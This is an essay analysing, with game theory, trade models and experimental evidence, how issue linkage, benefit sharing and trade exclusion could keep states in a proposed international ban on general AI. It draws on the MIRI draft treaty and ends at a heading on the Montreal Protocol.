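# Issue Linkage and Benefit Sharing as Inducements to Stay in a Ban on General AI

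## What a ban on general AI asks of states, and who would need a reason to stay

A ban on general AI is a proposed international agreement under which states would refrain indefinitely from building artificial intelligence that can match or exceed humans across most tasks. Tool AI, meaning narrower systems for work such as medical diagnosis or translation, would stay legal. Supporters fear that humans could lose control of more capable systems, possibly leading to human extinction. States that comply would give up a technology that might bring great wealth and military power, and each would have to believe that the others were giving it up too.

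Governments may therefore want something in return. An inducement is anything that states offer to make membership worth more than leaving or staying out. One is issue linkage, which makes cooperation in another area, such as trade, conditional on AI restraint. Another is benefit sharing, which gives other states access to AI resources, AI systems or the income from them.

No such ban is in force, so claims about how states would behave under one rest on draft texts, theory and the record of older treaties. Diplomacy has so far produced only declarations. In September 2026 a group of leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of Finland. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that 21 countries and the European Commission backed it, and that they want mandatory testing and possibly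 an international oversight body. The same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) noted in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to halt the most dangerous AI development.

Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, went further. The bill they outlined in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and would make it US policy to seek international agreements to do the same. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans controlled that September. Supporters of November's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) pledged to test the most powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents,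 according to Teige (2026) in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General was still urging states to set up safeguards within a year, Euronews reported on 24 November (2026).

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published the full text of a draft ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The draft has fifteen articles, with commentary. It targets superintelligence, defined as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before anyone builds human-level systems that could automate AI research, so in practice the draft is a ban on general AI.

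The main limits concern training, the computation that produces a model. The draft counts this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and sets these rules:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must open its code and data to review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
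- Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody needs permission.
- Further training of models that already exist has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Developers have released many strong models publicly and no treaty can call them back, but it can stop large modifications.

The top limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so members would be outlawing a kind of training run that their companies had already carried out. A cap on computation would also become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and better AI chips. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000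 worth in 2025) must move into a declared, monitored facility within 120 days.

Members may still run their existing models and build specialised systems for uses such as drug discovery, climate modelling and self-driving cars, in some cases above the 10^24 limit under supervision. These permissions depend on when the treaty starts. Scher and colleagues assumed that running the models of 2025 would do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They argue that if models can already automate much of AI research when a treaty starts, the treaty has to control use as well as training. Members would then be giving up far more, so the inducements would have to be larger.

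An Executive Council holds power, and each member has a veto. In MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits but a fifteen-member council that decides mostly by majority, and a yearly conference where each state has one vote. The US-China version offers a middle-sized country no vote, but the council members fund the regular budget. Under the other version, the country would get a vote but have to pay a share of the costs.

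Membership also gives a state the right to own or operate AI chips in significant quantities, which no other state may do. Chip sales between members are approved by default, and sales to states that never joined are refused by default. Scher and colleagues describe the right to make and hold chips as a "positive incentive to join". But states could get part of this benefit without joining, by renting monitored chips inside member states over the internet. The commentary mentions closing this gap, but the treaty text leaves it open.

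The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might need to last decades. A member may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad, into the custody of a party the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Even after it leaves, other members may respond to evidence of forbidden development with what the draft calls Protective Actions. These begin with sanctions and similar pressure and may include cyber sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

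Lawful exit is thus nearly useless as a route to general AI. A government that wanted the technology would leave without following the procedure, or cheat in secret while remaining a member. Scher and colleagues accept that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons under UN sanctions. The two founding members, the United States and China, would be even harder to hold to the ban, because a short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs consensus on the council, and nothing in the draft removes the vote of a council member under suspicion. Either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the right of any member to take Protective Actions alone, with a council review afterwards.

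### Four kinds of state

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China would attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing economic sanctions where those offers fail. They may be right that these states would sign, but that explains little about what would keep each government in the ban for decades, and governments would be giving up quite different things.

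The leading rivals, the United States and China, have the most to lose from a ban, and nobody else is rich enough to compensate them. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own plan. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. So each rival most needs matching restraint from the other, with enough inspection to make it believable, and money would be a poor substitute for that.

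The places that control chip production would also need a reason to stay. Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips used in AI, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that produce them. The ban would hurt their business, because the council could cap yearly output of AI chips and the research restrictions would stop the improvements that persuade customers to replace old ones. The obvious offer is compensation for lost sales, though Taiwan might care more about its security. Taiwan's disputed status also makes signing awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest that it do what it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where it is not a party but accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

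States with many chips but no frontier developers or chip factories, such as some of the Gulf monarchies, could train a large model quickly. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, and 1,000 could do it in about twelve days. These governments have spent heavily on data centres and will want to keep earning money from them. The draft allows this with inspectors present, and a state that left would lose the hardware. Of the four groups, this one probably has the strongest reason to stay under the draft's terms.

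Most states have little AI industry. In the first year of a ban, they would give up almost nothing and would be unable to break it. They would, however, give up the option of developing general AI later, and the value of that option depends on how well the research restrictions work. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and a country that posed no threat when it signed might come to pose one. Shared computing access, useful tool AI or money could all appeal to such states.

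### Joining is one decision, complying is another

A payment on signature, or an import ban against outsiders, can make joining the ban better for a government than staying out. But each year after joining, the state decides again whether to comply, and the signing payment gives it no reason to, because it keeps the money either way. Its only reason to comply is what the other members can still take away. A member that secretly breaks the ban keeps collecting its benefits until somebody catches it.

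No world government could compel the United States or China to keep such a treaty. For them at least, the ban would have to be close to self-enforcing, which means that each party keeps it because keeping it pays. The theory of repeated games gives a simple condition for this. Let G be the one-off gain from breaking the agreement, and L the yearly loss that follows, starting the year after. Let d be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a state values next year's payoff against this year's. Seen from today, the losses add up to dL + d²L + d³L and so on without end, which comes to L × d/(1 − d). The state stays if

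G ≤ L × d/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.9/0.1, or 9. An inducement worth $10 billion a year that the other members would withdraw after a breach would therefore keep a member in the ban if its one-off gain from breaking out were no more than $90 billion. If the gain were $60 billion, there would be $30 billion of slack, meaning conditions could worsen by that much before the state did better by breaking out.

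The formula assumes that the other members notice the breach promptly and can impose the loss forever. Secrecy makes prompt detection less likely, and a state that succeeded in building general AI might no longer need the trade or the chips that others were withholding. If the losses last only two years before that point, the multiplier at d = 0.9 is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and the same loss of $10 billion a year deters a breach only if the gain is less than $17.1 billion. This seems to be the main reason to doubt that inducements alone could keep a state in the ban if it believes it is close to success.

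### When no payment is needed

G may be zero or negative for some governments. A state that expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to ruin it along with everyone else gains nothing by racing to build one, so paying it to abstain would waste money. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when this holds. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban, but the paper sets out its mathematics in full, so anyone can check it.

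In their model two states each choose once, to race or to pause. Pausing is perfectly safe. If a state that raced wins, the assumed risk of catastrophe for both sides is 15 percent. Four variables settle what each state prefers:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win, which counts as 1;
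- technological uncertainty, which makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead.

Different values produce four situations. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause because the harm from a catastrophe would be too great. In "Preemption" both race because each fears the other's victory more than it fears disaster. In "Trust" each would pause if it could be sure the other would. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to overtake.

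If two states are evenly matched in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that each will match the other's pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each will pause whatever the other does, so neither needs paying. Between the two figures is the "Trust" region, where reliable inspection could replace a payment.

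The lower boundary depends on the 15 percent figure, and rises from 1.6 to about 2.9 if the figure is 5 percent instead. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent as a reasonable reading of surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The danger that governments perceive matters more, in any case. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perception has grown since 2023, citing opinion polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes. These are fair evidence of worry, but weaker evidence that any government is ready to stop.

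An inducement has a clear use in "Subversion." In a version of the same contest, the leader has a gap of 0.2, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause, and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard's expected payoff is then about 0.12 if it pauses and 0.21 if it races, so an inducement worth 0.09 of a safe win would be enough to make it pause. The leader's expected payoff is 0.88 if the laggard pauses and only 0.51 if the laggard races. The leader could pay four times the 0.09 needed and roughly break even, provided that a unit of payoff is worth about the same to both and that the payment stops when the laggard's restraint does.

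A permanent ban would be harder to sustain than this sum suggests. In the model, someone still wins safely after a mutual pause, and the leader's 0.88 is its expected share of that prize. A permanent ban would remove that prize, so the leader may also need a reason to stay. The model also covers only one round, so it leaves out later years in which either side could withdraw a benefit or break a promise. Nine percent of the value of a safe superintelligence would also be an enormous sum for one government to give its chief rival, if the technology is worth anything like what its developers hope.

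## Issue linkage: how cooperation on one matter can enforce restraint on another

Conconi (2018) notes in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, a survey of the economic literature, that governments rarely pay each other in cash for concessions. More often they offer something on a different subject. James Sebenius defined issue linkage in 1983 as the simultaneous discussion of two or more issues for joint settlement. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage*, Carraro and Marchiori (2003) count his work and a 1979 paper by Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett among the pioneering studies. Ernst Haas studied linkage in international organisations at about the same time.

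Governments use linkage for two purposes. One is to strike a deal that one side would refuse if it covered a single issue. *Linking of Repeated Games* (Folmer and von Mouche, 2007) gives an example with two players, who could be countries. On one issue, the outcome with the highest total gives the first country 5 and the second −1, so the second would refuse it. On another issue, the payoffs are reversed. If the countries cooperate on each issue separately, each gets 3 in total. If each gives way on the issue that matters more to the other, each gets 4. The paper mentions a real exchange of this sort between the European Union and Russia, over Russian membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and Russian participation in the Kyoto climate agreement.

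The other purpose is to make states keep a deal they have already signed. WTO members can respond to a breach of intellectual property rules with trade barriers, and the reverse is also possible. Ecuador won permission to ignore its intellectual property obligations towards the European Union in retaliation for the EU's policy on banana imports, according to Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*. Conconi calls this enforcement linkage, and calls the exchange of concessions negotiation linkage. (States can also use trade to push others into joining, for example with tariffs against non-members.)

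A ban on general AI would probably need a treaty that links it to other subjects and makes the obligations on each enforceable, but a treaty can easily link subjects without making the obligations enforceable. Conconi cites a comparison of 14 EU trade agreements with 14 American ones. The European agreements had almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside the WTO's mandate, but many of these obligations were not legally enforceable.

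### Pooling the punishments

The mathematics of enforcement linkage comes from research on price-fixing. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) asked when competing in several markets makes it easier for firms to collude. A firm that undercuts its rival in one market may face retaliation in all of them, so it has more to lose. The same argument applies to states if we replace markets with the issues on which states cooperate.

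As before, a state keeps a single agreement if its gain from cheating, G, is no more than its future losses, L × d/(1 − d). Suppose two states cooperate on trade (T) and on AI restraint (A), and each punishes a breach only on the subject where it happened. Both of these conditions then have to hold:

G(T) ≤ L(T) × d/(1 − d)

G(A) ≤ L(A) × d/(1 − d)

Now suppose that any breach ends cooperation on both subjects. A state that has decided to cheat on AI will lose the trade deal anyway, so it may as well cheat on trade too and take both gains. One condition replaces the two:

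G(T) + G(A) ≤ [L(T) + L(A)] × d/(1 − d)

If both separate conditions hold, the pooled one does too. The pooled condition can also hold when one of the separate ones fails, because slack on one subject makes up for a shortfall on the other. The following example uses invented values, again with d = 0.9 and a multiplier of 9.

| | Yearly value | Future loss from cheating | Gain from cheating | Slack |
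|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade alone | 1 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| AI restraint alone | 0.5 | 4.5 | 6 | −1.5 |
| Both, pooled | 1.5 | 13.5 | 8 | 5.5 |

On its own, the AI agreement would fail, because the state would gain 6 by cheating and lose only 4.5. If the punishments are pooled, the state would gain 8 by cheating on both agreements and lose 13.5, so it keeps both. It continues to do so until the gain from cheating on the AI agreement exceeds 11.5, almost twice its starting value.

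Pooling also reduces the patience states need to sustain AI restraint. With these numbers, AI restraint alone survives only if d is at least 0.92, while the pooled agreement survives if d is at least 0.84. Trade cooperation alone survives if d is at least 0.67.

Linkage gains nothing when governments are symmetric and the issues are symmetric and separate, because it raises the temptation to cheat and the punishment together. Conconi calls this Bernheim and Whinston's irrelevance result. So an AI ban could not rely on another treaty that was itself barely holding. It would need a partner agreement with plenty of slack, and governments cannot use the same slack twice. If the trade deal above already supported another promise with a shortfall of 6, only 1 would be left, less than the 1.5 the AI agreement needs.

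### Creating enforcement or only moving it

Limão objects that linkage may strengthen one agreement by weakening the other. In his model, two identical countries each set a tariff on imports and a tax on polluting production. Without an agreement, each would choose a higher tariff and a lower pollution tax than is best for the two together. The countries can also cooperate partially, by settling for low tariffs if they cannot sustain free trade.

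Limão calls two policies independent if the benefit of changing one does not depend on the level of the other, as with car tariffs and whaling rules. When tariffs and pollution taxes are independent and tariffs are easier to enforce, linkage raises both. This happens because a small tariff does very little harm when trade is nearly free, but it noticeably reduces what a cheater could still gain by raising tariffs further. That leaves spare enforcement power, and the countries do better by using it on pollution.

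The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the AI temptation in the example rises to 11.7. A country that cheats on both AI and trade then gains 13.7 and loses 13.5, so the pooled agreement no longer holds. If the partners let each other charge a small tariff, the yearly value of trade falls from 1 to 0.99 and the gain from cheating on trade falls from 2 to 1.62. A country that cheats on both now gains 13.32 and loses 13.41, so the ban survives. But consumers pay more for imports, and Limão points out that groups who lose from this may vote against linkage even when it benefits the country as a whole.

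In Limão's model, linkage can add enforcement when the two policies are strategic complements, meaning that raising one makes raising the other more worthwhile. A country that raises its tariff shelters its own factories, which then produce and pollute more. Its pollution tax becomes more useful to it, so it has less reason to cut the tax at the same time. Cheating on both policies therefore gains less than the sum of the gains from cheating on each separately. The punishment for cheating on both is also worse than the sum of the separate punishments. When the partner retaliates with a tariff, its factories expand too, and more of their pollution crosses the border just as the partner stops taxing it. If joint cheating gained 7 instead of 8 in the example, slack would rise from 5.5 to 6.5 without any sacrifice on trade.

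This works only if the harm crosses borders and governments care enough about it. Limão therefore doubts that linkage would create enforcement in poor countries, which may care little about pollution. It also works only if producers who compete with imports are not too powerful. A government that strongly favours them gains more from cutting their tax once a tariff has made them bigger, so cheating on both the tax and the tariff becomes more attractive.

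Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, found a similar gain from linking entirely separate subjects when the player values its total payoff with diminishing returns. Firms may do so because of managers' pay schemes, taxes or imperfect financial markets. Suppose a government has two identical agreements and values its total payoff at the square root. Each agreement yields 2 a year while both sides keep it, 7 in a year when the government cheats on it, and 0 after it collapses. Cheating on one agreement raises the total from 4 to 9 for a year and then lowers it to 2. In square roots, the government gains 1 and afterwards loses 0.59 a year, so it cooperates only if d is at least 0.63. If the partner ends both agreements after any breach, the government that cheats will cheat on both. It then gains 1.74 and afterwards loses 2 a year, so a d of 0.47 is enough to deter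 it. Linkage helps even though the agreements are identical, because losing both reduces the value the government places on its total by more than twice as much as losing one.

*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, in which Spagnolo applied the idea to governments, calls issues "substitutes" when linking them adds enforcement. In Limão's model, the issues must instead be "complements" for linkage to add enforcement, because a government that cheats moves the two policies in opposite directions, raising the tariff and cutting the tax. When issues are complements in Spagnolo's sense, linkage reduces enforcement, and governments may do better to hand the issues to separate agencies.

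None of this work is about AI, so we have to infer which case AI restraint resembles. Trade in cars or grain looks nearly independent of it. Linking the two could shift enforcement towards the ban, perhaps weakening cooperation on trade, but would probably add little enforcement overall.

Chips seem different because a state needs them to break the ban. While the ban holds, a country that imports its chips would mainly lose tool AI if its supply were cut off. If the ban has collapsed and others are racing, the same cutoff would leave it without the hardware to compete. Losing both the ban and the chip supply is worse than the sum of the two losses, so linkage should add enforcement for this country. The opposite may be true of a country that controls the supply. It could train a forbidden model and cut off its rivals' chips at the same time, and would probably gain more from doing both than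 from the two breaches separately.

The evidence on Limão's conditions is also mixed. The harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence would certainly cross borders, but it is uncertain how much weight governments give it. A state with an ambitious chip industry also has a lobby that would welcome an end to imports. So linking AI restraint to the chip trade probably works best on importers that fear uncontrolled AI and have no chipmakers to protect. It is least promising for the United States, which matters most to the ban.

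### Evidence from military alliances

Testing whether linkage works is hard because treaty records leave out failed negotiations. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, addressed this by searching diplomatic histories for failed attempts to form military alliances and adding them to a database of signed ones. This produced 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, each with at least one European power, of which 181 ended in an alliance. Alliances are a good test case because states usually negotiate them separately from trade, so a trade clause in one is very likely a deliberate link.

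Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, compared negotiations from 1860 onwards in which someone offered trade cooperation with similar ones in which no one did. Poast estimated that an offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have left out some offers in talks that failed, which would make linkage look more effective than it was. After allowing for this, Poast put the largest possible effect at 23 points.

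These large effects are estimated from very few cases. Over the whole period from 1815, only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade. Between 1815 and 1859 the estimated effect of a trade offer was minus 51 points, though from an even smaller sample. Poast argues that European governments did not value free-trade agreements much until Britain and France signed one in 1860. In 1816, for instance, Spain asked Britain for help against rebellions in its colonies, but refused when Britain wanted the colonies opened to trade in return. Any offer tied to an AI ban would have to be something the other government wanted.

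All of this measures whether states reached an agreement. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) offers a second, less direct test of whether they kept it. It examines buffer states, which lie between two warring or recently warring rivals. Allies are often reluctant to stand by buffer states because they are so likely to be invaded. Buffer states whose alliances had trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies than buffer states in other alliances, as well as fewer invasions and fewer attacks by third parties.

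Poast's argument that if linkage helps in such hard cases, it should help almost anywhere seems too strong. Allies may add trade clauses mainly to alliances they already intend to honour, in which case the clause reflects commitment rather than causing it. Invasions also depend on what the enemy does, not just on the ally. And allies want each other to be strong, whereas the main parties to an AI ban would be rivals.

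### When a quarrel spreads

If states use trade to enforce the ban, a failure of the ban can also end trade cooperation. If the governments in the example are less patient, so that d = 0.8 and the multiplier is 4, the trade agreement still holds on its own, because a state that cheats gains 2 and loses 4. The AI agreement alone fails, as before. When the two are linked, a state that cheats on both gains 8 and loses only 6, so both agreements collapse, although the states could have kept the trade agreement by leaving it separate. *Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) derives this result and suggests that a casual reader of the earlier literature might miss it.

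They also tested linkage in the laboratory. Each participant repeatedly played two prisoner's dilemmas, games in which both players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Cheating paid more in one game than in the other. Some participants had the same partner in both games, and others had a different partner in each. In theory, a shared partner should have made cooperation easier for moderately patient players, but average cooperation did not rise. Players with a shared partner did link the games, and often responded to cheating in one by cheating in both. More pairs ended up cooperating in both games, but more also ended up cooperating in neither, and the two effects cancelled out. A second experiment, designed so that linkage should have helped even more, gave the same result. The published version, *Multigame Contact* (2024), kept the original conclusion. Participants playing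 for small sums are a poor stand-in for governments, but diplomatic disputes can also spread from one issue to another.

False alarms make this worse. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) considers two markets where firms cannot tell bad luck from cheating. Each market has a one in four chance of a bad result that ends cooperation there, even when nobody has cheated. If firms keep the markets separate, cooperation survives in both with probability 9/16, in only one with probability 6/16, and in neither with probability 1/16. If a bad result in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance that it survives in both is still 9/16, but the chance that it survives in neither rises to 7/16. On average, cooperation survives in 1.5 markets without the link and 1.125 with it.

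Thomas also finds that linking a market where everything is visible to one where cheating is hard to see may not raise profits. If the second market produces many false alarms, firms do better to keep the two separate. The AI case is uncomfortably similar, since customs records show quite clearly who has raised a tariff, while a secret training run might look much like legal computing. Better inspection would therefore make linkage safer as well as making cheating easier to catch.

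Other economists doubt linkage for a related reason. In *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements*, Long, Richardson and Stähler (2023) model countries that are free to leave an agreement and do not know how valuable it will be to them later. They find that ringfencing, or keeping each subject in its own agreement, does better than linkage. An earlier version of the paper (2019) limited this finding to cases where the uncertainty is large enough. It surely is for general AI, since nobody can say what the technology would be worth in twenty years. Carraro and Marchiori add that linkage may bring more countries into the agreement that lacked members but drive some out of the other one.

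The threat to end trade must also be credible. Ending trade hurts the country that ends it, so after a breach both sides may prefer to settle and keep trading. Limão acknowledges that such a threat might not be carried out. If governments expect forgiveness, the future trade losses they expect fall below the 9 units in the example, and the threat does less to support the ban.

Linking only part of the trade relationship can limit the damage. In the original example, with d = 0.9, the AI agreement is short by 1.5 and trade has 7 to spare. If trade can be divided into equal and separate parts, linking a quarter of it supplies 1.75, which is enough. A false alarm would then put only that quarter at risk. But partial linkage leaves a thinner margin, because the ban would fail once the AI temptation passed 6.25, compared with 11.5 under full linkage.

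## Trade exclusion: making it costly to stay outside

A state that never joined the ban has made no promise, so punishments for breaking one do not deter it. It may also do better than the members by free riding. If their restraint makes an uncontrolled superintelligence less likely, the outsider is safer too, while its own AI companies carry on as before.

A ban might begin with many outsiders. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), 118 of the 193 UN member states have taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven have taken part in all of them. Most of the 118 are in the Global South.

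Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use a simple game to show how strong the temptation to stay out can be. Five countries each decide whether to provide something that benefits all of them, which here could be AI restraint. A country that restrains itself gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2, but forgoes a private gain of 5. If all five restrain themselves, each gets 10. If none does, each gets 5. But if four do, the fifth gets 13 by staying out and only 10 by joining. A country does better by 3 if it stays out, however many others join, so nobody joins.

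A treaty whose members decide together helps a little. Three members would get 6 each, which is more than 5. If one of them left, the other two would get only 4 each from restraint and would abandon it, so nobody leaves. But a fourth country would get 8 by joining and 11 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members, even in a world of 200 countries. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, reviewed earlier models of this kind and concluded that stable agreements generally have few members.

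*Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) argues that this is too gloomy. In its model, countries can abandon an agreement and negotiate again. After a series of small, short-lived agreements, patient countries can arrive at a large one that lasts without sanctions or payments. They must believe that success is possible but hard to repeat, or they would leave in the hope of free riding on the next agreement. Climate policy can survive a few failed treaties, but a ban on general AI might not, because somebody could build the technology in the meantime.

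Outsiders to an AI ban could also do more harm than ordinary free riders. A small country that ignores a climate treaty adds a little to global emissions, but a single outside project that built an uncontrolled superintelligence would make every member's sacrifices useless, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team points out. Outsiders with no such project still burden members, who have to pay to monitor them. Researchers may also move to these countries, and their companies may undercut members' companies, which then lobby their own governments against the ban. So it is more important for the ban to include the states with the chips and skills to build general AI than to have many signatories.

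### Nordhaus's climate club

The usual remedy is to attach a benefit that members can deny to outsiders. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest joint research, provided the results do not leak out. Others have suggested trade. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all goods from countries outside the group. Nordhaus tested the idea in a 15-region model of the world economy, combining four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 percent.

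In one example, the United States is considering joining a club of high-income countries with a carbon price of $25 a ton. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off if the club had a 4 percent tariff on outsiders. It would avoid $15.6 billion of harm from that tariff and gain $36.7 billion by taxing imports from the countries still outside. The gain from taxing outsiders would shrink as more countries joined, and would disappear once all had. But each new member would also add its own tariff against the remaining outsiders, making it more costly to stay out.

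No region joined when the tariff was zero. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 3 percent was enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a tariff of 5 percent achieved nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff failed to bring every region in. Cutting emissions was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which did them little harm because the club was small.

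Most states could not build general AI soon anyway, so for them a ban resembles the low end of Nordhaus's range, and a modest penalty might be enough to keep them in. For the few that could, the ban is probably closer to the $100 case, or worse.

### When outsiders can hit back

Nordhaus assumed that countries would first amend trade law to forbid retaliation against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg object that nobody would believe a promise not to retaliate, because a country that faces a tariff does better by imposing one in return. They model the outcomes with and without retaliation, assuming that all countries are alike and trade with one another.

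Three quantities matter if outsiders cannot retaliate. F is what a country gains by free riding, which is 3 in the game above. S is what a country would gain from its tariffs if it were the only member and taxed everybody else. T is what a country would lose if it were the only outsider and everybody else taxed it.

| Condition | Type of game | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| F is larger than both S and T | Prisoners' dilemma | Nobody |
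| F is smaller than S but larger than T | Chicken | Some countries |
| F is larger than S but smaller than T | Coordination | Everybody or nobody |
| F is smaller than both S and T | Full cooperation | Everybody |

In the chicken game, joining is profitable when there are many outsiders to tax, but staying out is bearable even when many members impose tariffs, so only some countries join. In the coordination game, a country does badly as either the only member or the only outsider, so it wants to do what most others do.

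Retaliation removes the profit from being an early member, since every country that the member taxes now taxes it back. The chicken game and full cooperation both disappear. Let v be the value to a country of having free trade rather than a trade war with one partner, and let n be the number of other countries. If F is larger than n × v, a country will stay out even if that means a trade war with every other country, and the game is a prisoners' dilemma. If F is smaller, it is a coordination game.

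The tipping point follows from a short calculation. A country that joins k members gets free trade with those k and loses it with the remaining n − k. Its net gain on trade is v × (2k − n), and it joins if this is more than F. So the tipping point is

k = n/2 + F/(2v)

This is always more than half of the other countries. So a government that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will find it safer to stay out, even though everyone would be better off if everyone joined.

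If a state expects general AI to transform its economy and its army, F could exceed everything the state gains from foreign trade. In that case, even a complete trade cutoff would fail. Fear of the technology reduces F, so trade penalties are most useful against a government that is already worried and needs only one more reason to join.

### Testing linkage in the laboratory

If countries are playing a coordination game, a treaty can reduce the risk of joining by taking effect only once enough countries have signed to pass the tipping point. If too few sign, those that did lose nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg compared this arrangement with one in which any country can start the linkage alone.

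In the experiment, 600 students at two German universities played in groups of five. The students did not know that the game was about trade or public goods. They handed in red cards to contribute and black cards to free ride, and earned four euro cents for each token. Each group first played five rounds of an unlinked game in which free trade was guaranteed. It then voted four times on whether to switch to a linked game, and played five rounds after each vote. In the linked game, contributors and free riders imposed tariffs on each other, so retaliation was automatic.

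In the unilateral treatments, one vote was enough to make the whole group play the linked game, and everyone could still choose either card. In the multilateral treatments, linking needed three of the five votes when the gains from trade were high and four when they were low, to match the tipping points. Those who voted for it then had to contribute for all five rounds. Each of these four treatments had 20 groups. If everyone contributed, each player earned 22 tokens a round with high trade gains and 14 with low ones.

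| Treatment | Groups that linked at the first vote | Groups that linked at the last vote | Contribution rate in linked groups, last phase | Payoff per round, linked / unlinked groups, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high trade gains | 80% | 80% | 94% | 21.7 / 17.9 |
| Multilateral, high trade gains | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.6 / 18.8 |
| Unilateral, low trade gains | 100% | 75% | 72% | 12.4 / 9.9 |
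| Multilateral, low trade gains | 40% | 75% | 100% | 14.0 / 10.2 |

When one player could start the linkage, groups tried it sooner but failed more often. With high trade gains, 19 of the 20 unilateral groups linked at some point, and 15 of those coordinated well. With low trade gains, all 20 tried it and fewer than half succeeded. At first, these groups earned slightly less than before they linked, 10.8 tokens a round instead of 11.3. In 15 of 18 cases, a group that failed either kept failing or gave up on linking. Multilateral groups that hesitated often linked later, and nearly always succeeded when they did.

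With low trade gains, players earned significantly more under the multilateral rule. In the last phase they averaged about 13 tokens a round across all groups, linked or not, compared with 11.8 under the unilateral rule. With high trade gains, earnings did not differ significantly overall, because groups under the unilateral rule started linking earlier. But the worst-performing quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule at both levels of trade gains.

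Two further treatments, with another 40 groups, required a majority vote but left everyone free to play either card afterwards. They did no better than the unilateral ones. In the published version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (2022), Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that linkage needs both a majority and a commitment by that majority.

The players were equal in size, unlike states, and no single free rider could destroy what the others had built. Still, the results support starting an AI ban with a treaty that takes effect only once the necessary members have signed, rather than with tariffs imposed by one or two governments. Because states differ so much in AI capacity, the treaty should probably need signatures from particular states, or from states that hold a set share of the world's AI chips, as well as a minimum number of signatures, to take effect.

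### The Montreal Protocol

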